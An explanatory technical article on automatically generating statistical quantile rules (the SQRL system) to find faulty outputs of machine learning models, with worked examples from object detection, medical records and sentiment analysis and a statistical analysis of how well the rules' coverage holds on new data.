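# Validity, expressivity and scalability in automatically generated tests for machine learning models

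## What a failure-finding rule is and what is asked of it

Developers usually test a machine learning model by running it on examples whose correct answers people have already written down, and reporting the share it gets right. Another method needs no such answers. The tester states a rule, which is a condition that correct outputs should usually satisfy, and a program looks for outputs that break it. One such rule is that a box labelled "car" should have roughly the proportions of a car. People can write a few rules by hand, but a large collection has to come from a program, and this requires criteria for what makes a generated rule good. Naik, Wu and colleagues (2023) proposed three requirements in *Do Machine Learning Models Learn Statistical Rules Inferred from Data?*: validity, expressivity and scalability.

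Their opening example comes from self-driving cars. EfficientPS is a vision model for panoptic segmentation, which means assigning every pixel of an image to a class and telling apart individual cars, riders and pedestrians. *Efficient Panoptic Segmentation* (Mohan and Valada, 2020) reported that the model ranked first for this task on the leaderboard of Cityscapes, a standard collection of urban street scenes, without extra coarse labels or help from other models. Yet in one street scene EfficientPS drew a box across the whole frame and labelled it "car". The box is as wide as the street, and the researchers point out on their project blog, DebugML, that no real car is nearly that wide for its height. A vehicle whose controller relied on the box might stop suddenly for an obstacle that does not exist.

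A mistake like this one barely affects an average score. Suppose a detector draws 10,000 boxes and 500 of them are wrong. Its accuracy is 95% whether the 500 are vans labelled as cars or cars as wide as the street. Naik and colleagues add that the less accurate of two models may even make more coherent predictions.

Mean average precision, the usual score for object detection, can also count poorly fitted boxes as correct. A box is correct when its label matches and it overlaps the true box by more than a threshold, typically 0.5. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If a box contains a whole pedestrian and has the right height but is 1.9 times as wide as it should be, the overlap is 1/1.9, or about 0.53, so the box passes. Naik and colleagues show a real example in which a "person" box covers almost two people and still counts as correct.

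### The oracle problem

Anyone who saw the street-wide car would know it was wrong, but nobody looks at most of a model's outputs, and a program that checks them needs a way to tell right from wrong. Software engineers call this a test oracle, and they call the difficulty of getting one the oracle problem. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term "test oracle" to William Howden in 1978 and defines an oracle as a procedure that distinguishes a system's correct behaviours from its incorrect ones.

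*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) uses a function that reports whether a year is a leap year to show why it is hard to judge a program's output. Running the function on 1900 and reading the answer, "false", is easy. Checking that the answer is correct takes knowledge from outside the test, in this case the calendar rule that a year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400. For most real programs, nobody has the right answers in advance, and working them out by hand takes a lot of effort.

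Machine learning makes this worse. People train a model to find cars in photographs because they cannot write down a procedure for finding them, so they also have no procedure to check the model against. *Machine Learning Testing* (Zhang, Harman and colleagues, 2019) cites Davis and Weyuker's remark that nobody would need to write such programs if the correct answer were already known.

The usual substitute is a labelled test set, which covers very little of what a model encounters in use. *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (Kang, Raghavan and colleagues, 2020) estimates that Tesla's vehicles would see over 100 times more images in a day than the largest image dataset of the time contained. The paper also criticises formal verification, the attempt to prove properties of a model mathematically, because its guarantees cover only the test set and small changes to it.

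Testers of ordinary software have long used partial oracles, which can check some outputs without a full description of correct behaviour. One kind compares two runs of the same program. The sine of *x* should equal the sine of π − *x*, so if a program returns different values for the two, it has a bug, and the tester need not know either correct value. Another kind, the assertion, is a condition that a single output must meet. For a function that identifies leap years, an assertion might be that every year it reports as a leap year is divisible by 4. If the function returns "true" for 2023, the assertion fails, and the tester finds the bug without looking up the correct answer. If it returns "true" for 1900, which was not a leap year, the assertion still holds because 1900 is divisible by 4, and the tester misses the bug.

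Kang and colleagues applied the idea to machine learning as model assertions. A model assertion is a function that takes a model's inputs and outputs and returns a yes or no, or a score for how serious the suspected error is. One of their examples flags a car that vanishes from a single frame of video and is back in the next. Another compares the boxes from a vehicle's laser scanner with those from its camera. If they disagree, at least one of the two is wrong, but the assertion can't identify which. A medical example uses European cardiology guidelines, which require at least 30 seconds of signal before a doctor diagnoses atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder. A model's diagnosis should therefore not switch back and forth from moment to moment. Kang and colleagues accept that assertions may not completely specify correctness.

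Rules about models are also weaker than the leap-year assertion because a correct output can break them. A leap year is divisible by 4 by definition, so no correct answer can break the assertion. But the definition of a car doesn't fix the shape of the box around it. A stretch limousine seen from the side has an unusually wide box, and a hatchback mostly hidden behind a lorry can have an unusually narrow one. A rule about the shape of cars can therefore hold for most cars at best, so breaking it is evidence of a mistake but not proof.

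### Violations and faults

A rule is a condition on a model's inputs and outputs that a program can check and that correct outputs should usually satisfy. An output that breaks a rule is a violation. A fault is a wrong output, whether or not it breaks a rule. A false alarm is a correct output that breaks a rule, and a missed fault is a wrong output that breaks none.

| | Output is wrong | Output is correct |
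|---|---|---|
| A rule is broken | Fault found: the street-wide "car" | False alarm: a real limousine of unusual proportions |
| No rule is broken | Missed fault: a car-shaped "car" box around a garden shed | Correctly passed: an ordinary car in an ordinary box |

Barr and colleagues name the two ways of avoiding error. Let *D*(*a*) mean that the oracle accepts a behaviour *a*, and *G*(*a*) mean that *a* is right. *G* is the ground truth, an imagined oracle that always gives the right answer.

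- An oracle is sound if *D*(*a*) ⇒ *G*(*a*). Everything it accepts is right, so it misses no faults and the lower left cell of the table is empty.
- An oracle is complete if *G*(*a*) ⇒ *D*(*a*). It accepts everything that is right, so it raises no false alarms and the upper right cell is empty.

Test oracles cannot in general be both sound and complete, and Barr and colleagues add that nobody can know the ground truth itself except in the most trivial cases. The leap-year assertion is complete because it never rejects a correct answer, but unsound because it accepts 1900 as a leap year. A rule about the shape of cars is normally neither sound nor complete, so anyone who uses one has to ask how often it rejects correct answers and how often it accepts wrong ones.

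The columns of the table depend on what someone decides to count as wrong. The box around two pedestrians is correct by the usual overlap score, but anyone looking at it can see that it is wrong. It also breaks a rule that Naik and colleagues derived about the proportions of pedestrians. That violation is a false alarm if the overlap score is the standard, but Naik and colleagues present it, in line with common sense, as a fault that the score missed.

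A fault is also narrower than what some researchers call a bug. Zhang and colleagues define an "ML bug" as any imperfection in a machine learning item (the data, the learning program or the software framework) that makes actual conditions differ from required ones. A single bug in the training data might produce thousands of faults, and a rule that exposes one of them does not locate the bug.

### The three requirements

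Hand-written assertions leave a good part of the oracle problem in place, since somebody has to think of each one. In ordinary software testing, Fontes and Gay (2021), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate Test Oracles*, observe, oracles often serve only one test and take dedicated human effort to create. Naik and colleagues wanted a program to derive the rules from a model's training data instead. They first set down what a way of representing such rules has to achieve:

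- Validity: rules "must be valid for most of the data, but allow for exceptions or noise".
- Expressivity: they "must be capable of expressing or capturing complex phenomena and relations".
- Scalability: they "must be generatable without requiring human supervision on individual rules".

Validity prevents false alarms. A rule that catches the street-wide car is useful only if it also holds for nearly all the cars in the other images. Otherwise the tester has to read many reports about correct boxes. Allowing exceptions matters just as much. Researchers had earlier tried to build domain knowledge into models through strict logical constraints, and Naik and colleagues object that these can be too simple for noisy datasets full of exceptions. A rule about car shapes that had to hold for every box in the training data would need to be loose enough to allow the limousine, the sliver behind the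 lorry and every box that an annotator drew carelessly, and it might well then allow the street-wide car too.

Expressivity is a rule format's capacity to hold patterns rich enough to catch faults that simpler rules would miss. The rule that a box labelled "car" must be at least one pixel wide is vacuous, because it is true of every car in every dataset and practically no output will ever break it. If the shape of a box is not enough to expose an error, Naik and colleagues suggest, a rule could combine several attributes and allow different ranges of shapes at different positions in the image. They call expressivity "a competing requirement", and the one-pixel rule helps show why, since it is perfectly valid only because it is too loose to catch anything.

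The argument for scalability is that there are too many possible rules to write by hand. A rule needs a label, one or more measured features, and bounds on those features, and Naik and colleagues describe the number of possibilities as a combinatorial explosion. In a small hypothetical case, ten kinds of object and twenty measurements allow 200 rules about single measurements and another 1,900 about pairs of them. Somebody must also choose a lower and an upper bound for each rule. Even with enough time, experts may fail to think of the relevant features or to agree on the bounds. For example, most people would reject a car fifteen times as wide as it is high, but far fewer could say whether the limit should be four or six.

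The DebugML blog defines scalability and validity slightly differently from the paper. The blog's scalability requirement is looser, ruling out only "substantial" human supervision. The paper rules out human review of individual rules, but lets people decide beforehand what kinds of rule the program may generate. The blog also ties validity to the data from which the program generated the rules, so a rule could meet that standard and still fail on data from another city or another camera.

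The requirements also apply to different things. Validity is a property of a single rule, and anyone with the data can measure it by counting the examples that comply. Expressivity is mainly a property of the format and the whole set of rules it yields, because a narrow rule may be worth having if others cover what it leaves out. Scalability is a property of the process that generates the rules. A system can therefore do well on one requirement without showing that it meets the others. For example, a program that generated a million one-pixel rules would demonstrate only scalability.

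Mughal and Bilal recommend asking what one would point to in defending the verdict of an oracle that a language model produced. The question applies equally well to generated rules. One could defend the leap-year assertion by citing the definition of a leap year, but a rule that a program has drawn from data is supported only by the training examples, with whatever gaps and labelling errors they contain.

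A quantile is a cut-off below which a stated share of a set of numbers falls. For example, 99% of car boxes have a height-to-width ratio below the 0.99 quantile, or 99th percentile, of that ratio. A rule whose bounds are the 1st and 99th percentiles of the training data excludes about 2% of those data by design, and that 2% is its allowance for exceptions.

A mini-batch is a random group of examples used to compute a single statistic, such as an average. Mini-batches suit patterns that no single case can confirm or refute, such as a link between smoking and heart disease. A violation means that the group as a whole breaks the pattern, but it does not identify which outputs are wrong.

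## How rules are generated from training data

Naik and colleagues named their system SQRL, short for Statistical Quantile Rule Learning. The user gives it a training set and a template for the kind of rule they want. SQRL first writes out every rule that fits the template, leaving the numerical limits blank. It then sets these limits from the training data so that each rule holds for a fixed share of the examples, typically 98%.

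### The quantile rule and its variants

Let X be an example picked at random and φ(X) a statistic, which is a number that a program computes from the example, such as the height of a box divided by its width. A statistical quantile rule says that the statistic lies between two bounds, *a* and *b*, for which

P(*a* ≤ φ(X) ≤ *b*) = 1 − δ

P stands for probability, and δ is the exception rate, the share of the data that the rule may exclude. The bounds *a* and *b* are the δ/2 and 1 − δ/2 quantiles of the statistic, so a δ of 0.02 gives the 1st and 99th percentiles. Naik and colleagues instead give the size of each tail as (1 − δ)/2. This is probably a slip, because with the same δ each tail would hold 49% of the data, leaving only the middle 2% inside the bounds. DebugML uses the 1st and 99th percentiles for the same example.

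Suppose a training set contains 2,000 boxes labelled "car". The program computes a ratio for each box, sorts the ratios and sets the bounds so that the 20 lowest and the 20 highest fall outside. The resulting rule holds for 98% of these boxes by construction, so nobody has to judge whether it is true. The percentage may be higher or lower for new boxes.

Some statistics need only one bound. The one-sided rule is P(*a* ≤ φ(X)) = 1 − δ, so all permitted exceptions fall below *a*. If 98% of the car boxes in a training set were at least 15 pixels high, the rule would set 15 pixels as the minimum height. The rule about car shapes is two-sided because it has both a lower and an upper limit.

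A mini-batch rule bounds a statistic of a whole group of examples, such as its mean or standard deviation. For example, a rule could bound the average age of the patients with heart disease in a random batch. If the ages of such patients have a mean of 55 and a standard deviation of 7 years, and each batch contains about 2,000 of them, then the standard error of the average is 7/√2,000, or about 0.16 years. About 98% of batches will have an average within 0.36 years of 55, so the rule would bound the average at roughly 54.6 and 55.4. These bounds would be far too narrow for individual patients, but they suit an average because averages over large groups vary little. If the patients whom a model diagnoses with heart disease have an average age of 57, the batch breaks the rule, even though an individual patient could be diagnosed at 57 or at 40. Naik and colleagues compare bounds learned from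 repeated random batches to a classical confidence interval.

The logic rule is a way to bound statements that are only loosely true. "If a patient smokes, the patient has heart disease" is false of many smokers, so it cannot serve as a rule about individuals. SQRL instead measures how well the statement fits a batch and puts bounds on the fit. Naik and colleagues measure fit by the F1 score, which combines two shares: how many of the smokers have the disease, and how many of the people with the disease smoke. For this statement the score comes to

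F1 = 2 × (smokers with the disease) / (smokers + people with the disease)

In a hypothetical batch of 4,096 patients, 400 smoke, 2,000 have heart disease and 190 are in both groups. The F1 score is 380/2,400, or about 0.16. If other batches of training data give similar scores, the bounds might be 0.14 and 0.18. To test a model, the program replaces the true diagnoses with the model's. If the model diagnoses heart disease in 2,000 patients from another batch with 400 smokers, and 300 of those diagnosed smoke, the score is 600/2,400, or 0.25, and the batch breaks the rule. Smoking is more closely tied to heart disease in the model's diagnoses than in the training data. A score below 0.14 would also break the rule, so the statement can describe patients poorly and still give a usable rule.

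Many statistics are impossible to compute from raw data. A photograph is a grid of pixels, so the height of a car in it can't be measured until a person or program draws a box around the car. A neural rule therefore applies the statistic to the output of a neural network *f*, giving φ(*f*(X)) in place of φ(X). If *f* is an object detector, for example, the statistic could be the number of pedestrians it finds in a street scene. The network may be the model under test or a separate one, in which case the separate network's errors can produce violations even when the tested model is right.

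A rule can combine several of these forms. The rule about cars is neural because it concerns boxes that a detector draws, two-sided because it has an upper and a lower bound, and conditional because it applies only to boxes labeled "car".

### From a template to the car rule

There is no limit to the rules one could write in these forms, so a person has to narrow the choice. The user does this in a rule schema, which fixes the labels, the statistics, the form of the rule and the exception rate. The schema in Naik and colleagues' running example amounts to four lines:

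- labels: car, person, rider, …
- statistics: aspect ratio, …
- form: if the label is Y, then θ_lb ≤ φ(x) ≤ θ_ub
- share of the data that must comply: 1 − δ = 0.98

The symbols θ_lb and θ_ub are placeholders for a lower and an upper bound. For mini-batch rules, the schema also sets the batch size. Earlier programs that learned logical rules from databases also needed a person to specify the permitted forms beforehand.

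Naik and colleagues define SQRL's task by three conditions on its output. Every rule must be consistent with the schema, using only labels and statistics that the user included. The output must be exhaustive, containing every rule the schema permits. And each rule must be valid, holding for a fraction 1 − δ of the dataset. Exhaustiveness is the unusual condition, because it makes SQRL include uninteresting rules that a person searching for the most promising ones would leave out.

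In the first phase SQRL goes through the schema and writes one abstract rule for every permitted combination. An abstract rule has its label and statistic in place but no numbers:

if the label is "car", then θ_lb,car ≤ aspect ratio ≤ θ_ub,car

The schema also produces a rule for people and another for riders, each with its own pair of blanks. With *m* labels, *n* statistics and at most *k* statistics in a rule, the work grows in proportion to *m* × *n*^*k*. Doubling the labels doubles the work, but doubling the statistics multiplies it by four when *k* is 2 and by eight when *k* is 3.

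The second phase turns abstract rules into concrete ones. The program draws random examples or mini-batches from the training set, computes the statistic for each and uses percentiles of the resulting values as bounds. Finding the percentiles is a matter of sorting, which takes little compute even for large datasets.

Bounds that fit the training data may fit other data badly, so SQRL can repeat the calculation on a validation set, a portion of the data held back for the purpose. It then compares the two intervals by the Jaccard index, the length they share divided by the total length they cover. The overlap score for boxes in object detection is the same measure applied to areas. If the training bounds are *a*₁ and *b*₁ and the validation bounds are *a*₂ and *b*₂, the index is

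J = [min(*b*₁, *b*₂) − max(*a*₁, *a*₂)] / [max(*b*₁, *b*₂) − min(*a*₁, *a*₂)]

Suppose the training set gives an aspect ratio between 0.40 and 1.60, and the validation set gives 0.50 to 1.70. The intervals overlap from 0.50 to 1.60, a length of 1.10, and together they cover 0.40 to 1.70, a length of 1.30. The index J is therefore 1.10/1.30, or about 0.85. SQRL keeps a rule if J exceeds 1 − ε, where ε is a tolerance the user chooses. A tolerance of 0.2 would keep this rule and a tolerance of 0.1 would discard it. A one-sided rule has an infinite interval, so the program replaces the missing bound with the lowest or highest value of the statistic in the whole dataset.

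When the training and validation intervals do not overlap, the formula gives a negative J, but the published algorithm compares the absolute value of J with the threshold. If the training interval runs from 0.10 to 0.12 and the validation interval from 0.90 to 0.92, J is −0.78/0.82, or −0.95. Read literally, the algorithm would keep this rule at a tolerance of 0.1 although the intervals do not overlap. A reimplementation can avoid this problem by setting J to zero whenever the intervals are disjoint.

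For cars, Naik and colleagues took the bounds from KITTI, a collection of street scenes recorded from a moving vehicle. The concrete rule is

if the label is "car", then 0.07 ≤ aspect ratio ≤ 2.77

In their conference poster, Naik and colleagues report that 98% of the ground-truth cars satisfy this rule. They list no validation set for object detection, so for this rule they seem to have skipped the Jaccard comparison, which DebugML describes as optional.

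DebugML defines the aspect ratio as height divided by width, so a car box may be up to 2.77 times as high as it is wide, or up to about 14 times (1/0.07) as wide as it is high. The street-wide "car" that EfficientPS drew is even flatter and breaks the rule, but only by a small margin. A box 2,000 pixels wide breaks the rule if it is 130 pixels high (a ratio of 0.065) but passes if it is 150 pixels high (0.075).

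The printed bounds may have come from the opposite ratio, width divided by height. Naik and colleagues also give a rule for people with bounds of 0.35 and 0.57, which describes standing people only if that ratio is used. The car bounds would also look more natural, since a car seen from the side could well be 2.77 times as wide as it is high, and a sliver of a car behind a lorry could be 14 times as high as it is wide. The limit on wide boxes would then be about five times tighter than under DebugML's definition.

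### Rules about two statistics

A car's shape and its size in the image are related, and a rule about the aspect ratio alone ignores this. For object detection Naik and colleagues therefore also combined statistics in pairs. SQRL sorts the boxes of a class into four groups, or buckets, by one statistic, and then learns separate bounds for a second statistic within each bucket. One of the resulting rules groups cars by aspect ratio and bounds their width in pixels. Its first two parts are

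(ratio < 0.81 and 20.22 ≤ width < 1,655.17) or (0.81 ≤ ratio < 1.16 and 14.4 ≤ width < 614.24) or …

and two further buckets cover the taller shapes. Here the ratio must be height divided by width. Otherwise the first part would allow a box 1,655 pixels wide only if it were more than 2,000 pixels high.

A predicted box 800 pixels wide and 400 pixels high has a height-to-width ratio of 0.5, so it falls in the first bucket and passes. A box 800 pixels wide and 800 pixels high has a ratio of 1.0 and breaks the rule, because cars of that shape must be less than 614.24 pixels wide. Both boxes satisfy the simpler rule about shape.

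DebugML joins the parts with "and" where Naik and colleagues use "or". Taken literally, the "and" version is impossible for any box to satisfy, because a ratio cannot be both below 0.81 and at least 0.81.

The exception rate stays the same under this arrangement. If 2,000 cars divide evenly into four buckets of 500, the 1st and 99th percentiles leave out five boxes at each end of each bucket, or 40 boxes (2%) in all. The exceptions are different, however. A box can now be an exception because it is unusual for its shape, even if its width is unremarkable among cars in general.

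The pedestrian rule that the box around two people broke has the same structure. It groups people by vertical position in the image, measured at the bottom of the box, and bounds their aspect ratio:

| Bottom of the box (pixels from the top of the image) | Permitted height-to-width ratio |
|---|---|
| 433 or less | 0.70 to 4.4 |
| 434 to 468 | 0.85 to 4.81 |
| 469 to 513 | 1.07 to 5.0 |
| more than 513 | 1.20 to 5.61 |

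People whose boxes end lower in the image are usually nearer to the camera, so a square "person" box (ratio 1.0) violates the rule close up but not in the distance. Someone writing the rule by hand might have guessed that the acceptable ratio varies with distance, but would have had trouble quantifying the difference.

These pairs account for most of the rules about objects. The schema has seven classes and six statistics: aspect ratio, width, height, area, the horizontal position of the centre and the vertical position of the bottom edge. Each class gets six rules about single statistics and 6 × 5 = 30 rules about ordered pairs. The order matters because bounding the width of cars within groups of similar aspect ratio gives a different rule from bounding the aspect ratio of cars within groups of similar width. The total is 7 × (6 + 30) = 252 rules.

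### The rules for five tasks

Naik and colleagues ran SQRL on five tasks, with models that were current in 2023 or somewhat older. The public code, BrachioLab's *sqrl*, has a folder for each task.

| Task | Model | Statistics | Rules generated | Rules kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing heart disease from patient records | FT-Transformer | F1 scores of logical statements about 52 yes/no features | 292,129 | 400 |
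| Classifying photographs (ImageNet-X) | ResNet-34 | F1 scores of logical statements about 16 yes/no features | 73,032 | 340 |
| Detecting objects in street scenes | EfficientPS | Six measurements of boxes, singly and in pairs | 252 | 252 |
| Filling gaps in intensive-care records | SAITS | 35 medical measurements | 35 | 35 |
| Judging the sentiment of financial news | FinBERT | 26 emotion and topic scores from other models | 7,878 | 158 |

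The largest count comes from one of the datasets with the fewest raw attributes. The heart disease data record 11 attributes and a diagnosis for each of 70,000 patients. Some attributes, such as smoking, are yes-or-no. Naik and colleagues divided others, such as age, into eight ranges and made each range a yes-or-no feature, which brought the total to 52 features. Logical statements can combine these features in a great many ways.

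To learn the bounds for each statement, the study used 67 random batches of 4,096 patients from the training set and another 22 from the validation set. About 45,500 patients were available for training, so each was used about six times on average. Each pair of bounds is based on only 67 numbers, one per batch, which affects how closely the rules can meet the 98% target.

In ImageNet-X, a version of the ImageNet photo collection, people marked each image for 16 characteristics, such as whether the object has an unusual pose or background. The images fall into 17 broad classes, and the total of 73,032 rules works out to exactly 4,296 per class. The batches were much smaller here, at 256 images each, with 181 batches for learning the bounds and 79 for validation.

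The last column of the table gives the number of rules Naik and colleagues kept, which is not a count of the good rules. For heart disease they selected 200 rules for each of the two diagnoses (400 in total), and for photographs 20 for each of the 17 classes (340 in total). They chose those numbers themselves, so the totals don't show how many of the other rules would have passed the same check. For street scenes and intensive-care records they kept every rule.

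The intensive-care task is the simplest. The model has to fill the many gaps in hourly values of 35 measurements, recorded over 48 hours for 4,000 patients. SQRL made one rule per measurement. DebugML gives the example of the Glasgow Coma Scale, which doctors use to rate consciousness from 3 (no response) to 15 (fully alert). The rule is 3 ≤ score < 15. The lower bound matches the bottom of the scale, and SQRL found it from the data without access to any definition. The "less than" sign is presumably a misprint, because with it every fully alert patient's score would violate the rule.

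The coma rule also shows a limitation of using one exception rate for every rule. A score of 16 is impossible, so the upper limit of the scale should allow no exceptions, while a rule about the shape of cars needs some. SQRL treats both as quantile rules. *Beyond Accuracy* (Delplanque, Genevès and Layaïda, 2026) introduces a Rule Violation Score, which measures how far a model respects a set of rules and treats strict constraints differently from statistical regularities. Someone must supply the rules first, so the score would complement a generator such as SQRL, not replace it. Applying the score to a training set can also help find badly defined rules.

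Financial sentiment is the only one of the five tasks in which the rules use the statistics to determine the label, whereas the car rule uses the label "car" to bound the shape. The statistics for a sentence are the scores that other models give it. For instance, if a sentence scores between 0.0204 and 0.0234 for the topic of fitness and health, and between 0.0387 and 0.1408 for news and social concern, then its sentiment is neutral.

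FinBERT violated this rule on a sentence describing a Finnish retailer's web shop as the country's best known and most visited. According to the poster, the sentence scored 0.0210 for fitness and 0.077 for news. Both scores are within the bounds, so the rule required "neutral", but FinBERT predicted "positive". DebugML gives the news score as 0.141 and explains the violation by this score being outside the bounds. That cannot be right, because a rule of this form applies only to sentences within its bounds.

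Reversing the direction also means that the percentiles no longer show how often the rule holds. Suppose 98 of 100 neutral sentences have scores within certain bounds, and so do 49 of 100 positive or negative sentences. Only 67% of the 147 sentences within the bounds are neutral, so the percentiles of the neutral sentences alone don't justify the rule "if the scores are within these bounds, the sentence is neutral". How often the label follows from the scores has to be checked separately, and Naik and colleagues used a validation set of 387 sentences to narrow the 7,878 sentiment rules to 158.

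The total of 7,878 sentiment rules is consistent with counting each of the four buckets in a pair of scores as a separate rule. Each of the three labels would then have 26 rules about single scores and four rules for each of the 26 × 25 = 650 ordered pairs, which gives 3 × (26 + 650 × 4) = 7,878. In object detection, the four buckets together counted as one rule. If each bucket were counted separately there too, the 252 object rules would become 7 × (6 + 30 × 4) = 882.

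## Validity, or holding for most of the data

A rule helps a tester only if correct outputs seldom break it. The measure of this is coverage, the share of new correct examples that fall within the rule's bounds. If a program has taken the bounds *a* and *b* from training data, and X is a new correct example, then

coverage = P(*a* ≤ φ(X) ≤ *b*)

The bounds are now fixed numbers and only X varies. A rule is valid at the 98% level if its coverage is at least 0.98. Among 10,000 correct boxes, a rule with 98% coverage raises about 200 false alarms, and a rule with 95% coverage raises about 500.

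### Coverage and other meanings of validity

A rule can hold for all of its training data and still have low coverage of new data. Suppose a program is given only three cars, with aspect ratios of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, and uses the lowest and highest as bounds. The rule holds for all three, but a range set by three examples covers only half of new ones on average, by a formula derived below.

A rule can also have high coverage without stating a fact about the world. One of the car rules in SQRL limits some cars to a width of 1,655 pixels. Halving the resolution of the photographs would halve the width of the same cars in pixels, so the limit describes how cars appear in one set of images. Conversely, cars have four wheels, but a photograph rarely shows all four, so a rule requiring four visible wheels would have very low coverage.

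In research on testing neural networks, "validity" often refers to the test inputs. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, call an input valid if a human expert can confidently give it a label from the task's domain. A photograph of a car is an invalid input for a classifier of animals, although the classifier will still label it as one. They studied five programs that generate test images, usually by altering existing images whose labels are known. Automated checkers accepted 84% of the results as valid. A valid image may no longer match its original label. Of the altered house numbers that human judges could read, only 38% on average still showed the original digit. This kind of validity is independent of coverage. A clear photograph of a limousine is a valid input, but its correct bounding box may break a rule that holds for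 most cars.

Social scientists use "construct validity" to mean whether a measurement captures the concept it is supposed to. Here the measurement would be a count of rule violations, and the concept might be how often a model makes absurd mistakes. Even if every rule had 98% coverage, the count could mostly reflect how many objects in the images were partly hidden, because correct boxes around partly hidden objects often have odd shapes.

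### Why exceptions are necessary

A rule without exceptions must fit every box in the training data, including badly drawn ones. Suppose a rule sets a lower bound on the ratio of height to width for 2,000 car boxes, but may exclude the 20 lowest ratios. A single box that an annotator drew far too wide then has almost no effect on the bound. A badly drawn box would set the bound only if there were more than 20 such mistakes.

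A tester would like the rule to include rare but correct cases, such as the limousine, and exclude bad labels, such as the carelessly drawn box, but a percentile depends only on how extreme the number is. The rule also excludes the same share of boxes however many are wrong. If all 2,000 boxes were correct, it would still exclude 40 of them, so the protection against bad labels causes some false alarms even on perfect data.

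These false alarms may all fall on the same kind of object. If limousines make up 1% of cars and all of them lie outside the bounds, the rule can cover 98% of cars and no limousines. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (Hulsman, 2022) distinguishes marginal coverage, an average over all examples, from conditional coverage, which must hold for each kind of example separately. When the predicted quantity is a number, finite intervals cannot guarantee conditional coverage without further assumptions. SQRL's pair rules partly address this by setting separate bounds for cars of different shapes, but each set of bounds is then based on fewer examples.

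### Is a quantile rule valid by construction?

Naik and colleagues argue that nobody has to check their rules because the rules are "correct by construction". That is true for the training data, but how well a rule can be expected to hold for new data depends on the number of examples used to set its bounds.

Draw *n* values independently from the same source and use the lowest and highest as bounds. Then draw one more value. All *n* + 1 values came from the same process, so each has a chance of 1/(*n* + 1) of being the lowest and the same chance of being the highest. The new value falls outside the bounds only if it is one of these two extremes. Ignoring ties,

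P(new value outside) = 2/(*n* + 1)

P(new value inside) = (*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1)

The result holds whatever the shape of the distribution. SQRL based the heart-disease rules on 67 batches. Even the full range across those batches covers only 66/68 (97.1%) of new batches on average, which is below the stated 98%.

SQRL's actual bounds are narrower than the full range. It uses NumPy's percentile function, which by default puts the 1st percentile of 67 values about two thirds of the way from the lowest to the second lowest. The average coverage is then 1 − 2 × 1.66/68, or 95.1%, for a statistic spread evenly between its extremes, and would be a little higher for a bell-shaped one. A correct batch would break such a rule almost 5% of the time, more than twice the intended rate.

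These are averages over all the sets of 67 batches that the program might have drawn, but it draws only one. *Conformal Tradeoffs* (2026) points out, for a closely related method, that coverage varies from draw to draw but is fixed once the bounds are set. A tester may therefore want a stronger assurance, such as 95% confidence that this particular rule covers at least 98% of new examples. Statisticians call an interval with this property a tolerance interval.

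Hulsman gives the general result, which goes back to work by Samuel Wilks in 1941. The coverage of an interval from the *r*-th to the *s*-th smallest of *n* independent values follows a beta distribution, a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, with parameters *s* − *r* and *n* − *s* + *r* + 1. For the full range, *r* is 1 and *s* is *n*, and the chance that the coverage is below a share *p* comes to

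P(coverage < *p*) = *n* *p*^(*n*−1) − (*n* − 1) *p*^*n*

With *n* = 67 and *p* = 0.98 this is 0.61, so even the full range has only a 39% chance of covering 98% of new batches. The program would need 236 draws to reduce the probability of a shortfall to 5%. The table applies the same formulas to other sample sizes. All its figures assume independent draws, and the last column also assumes that the statistic is evenly spread.

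| Number of draws | Average coverage of the full range | Chance that the full range covers at least 98% | Average coverage of NumPy's 1st to 99th percentiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 (heart disease, validation) | 91.3% | 7% | 89.5% |
| 67 (heart disease, training) | 97.1% | 39% | 95.1% |
| 99 | 98.0% | 59% | 96.0% |
| 181 (photographs, training) | 98.9% | 88% | 96.9% |
| 236 | 99.2% | 95% | 97.2% |
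| 2,000 (hypothetical car boxes) | 99.9% | over 99% | 97.9% |

With 2,000 independent boxes the shortfall almost disappears, so the claim of validity by construction is close to right for a common object. It is much weaker for small groups. Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, point out that even a large dataset may leave few examples in each region once it is divided. If a rare class has 120 boxes and SQRL sorts them into four buckets of 30, the full range in each bucket covers on average only 29/31, or 93.5%, of new boxes.

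Naik and colleagues compare batch bounds to a confidence interval, which can be misleading. Proschan, in a report for the US National Bureau of Standards, separates confidence intervals, which are meant to contain a population's average, from tolerance intervals, which are meant to contain a share of the population. For example, the average ages of batches of heart patients might vary around 55 with a standard error of 0.16 years. A 98% confidence interval for the overall average, computed from 67 independent batches, would then be about 55 ± 0.04 years, and nearly four in five further batches would fall outside it. Testing new batches therefore requires the much wider tolerance interval.

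### Correcting the bounds

Conformal prediction puts bounds around a model's predictions so that the bounds contain the right answer at a chosen rate. It relies on the same ranking argument, and *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012) treats the classical tolerance regions as a special case of conformal prediction. Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues show that an ordinary sample quantile can have average coverage slightly below its target. Conformal prediction prevents this by calculating the rank from *n* + 1 instead of *n*, which moves the bound outwards.

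For a two-sided rule with 1% in each tail, the corrected lower bound would be the value with rank 0.01 × (*n* + 1), which is 0.68 for 67 draws. No value ranks below the first, so the method could guarantee 98% coverage only by omitting the lower bound and, for the same reason, the upper bound. A two-sided 98% rule needs at least 99 draws. A one-sided rule can use the whole 2% at one end and needs only 49, so SQRL's 67 batches could have supported one-sided rules at 98% or two-sided rules at 97%.

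Even with the correction, the guarantee applies only to average coverage. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) separates the mean of the beta distribution, which the usual guarantee controls, from its lower tail, which shows how often a sample gives poor coverage. With 99 draws, the mean is exactly 98%, but 41% of rules would still fall below it. A developer who generates thousands of rules should therefore expect many to miss the target.

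### Repeated draws from the same patients

The calculations so far treat the 67 batches as independent samples, but they share patients. Each batch contains 4,096 patients and the training set has about 45,500, enough for only 11 batches with no patient in common. The full range of 11 independent draws would cover 10/12 of new draws on average, or 83%. Collecting 236 separate batches would take nearly a million patients.

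SQRL reuses patients across batches, so the formulas describe further batches of the same 45,500 people. They don't account for sampling error in the training set, where smoking, for example, may be slightly more closely linked to heart disease than among patients in general. Drawing 10,000 batches would estimate the percentiles for these patients very precisely but wouldn't reduce that error.

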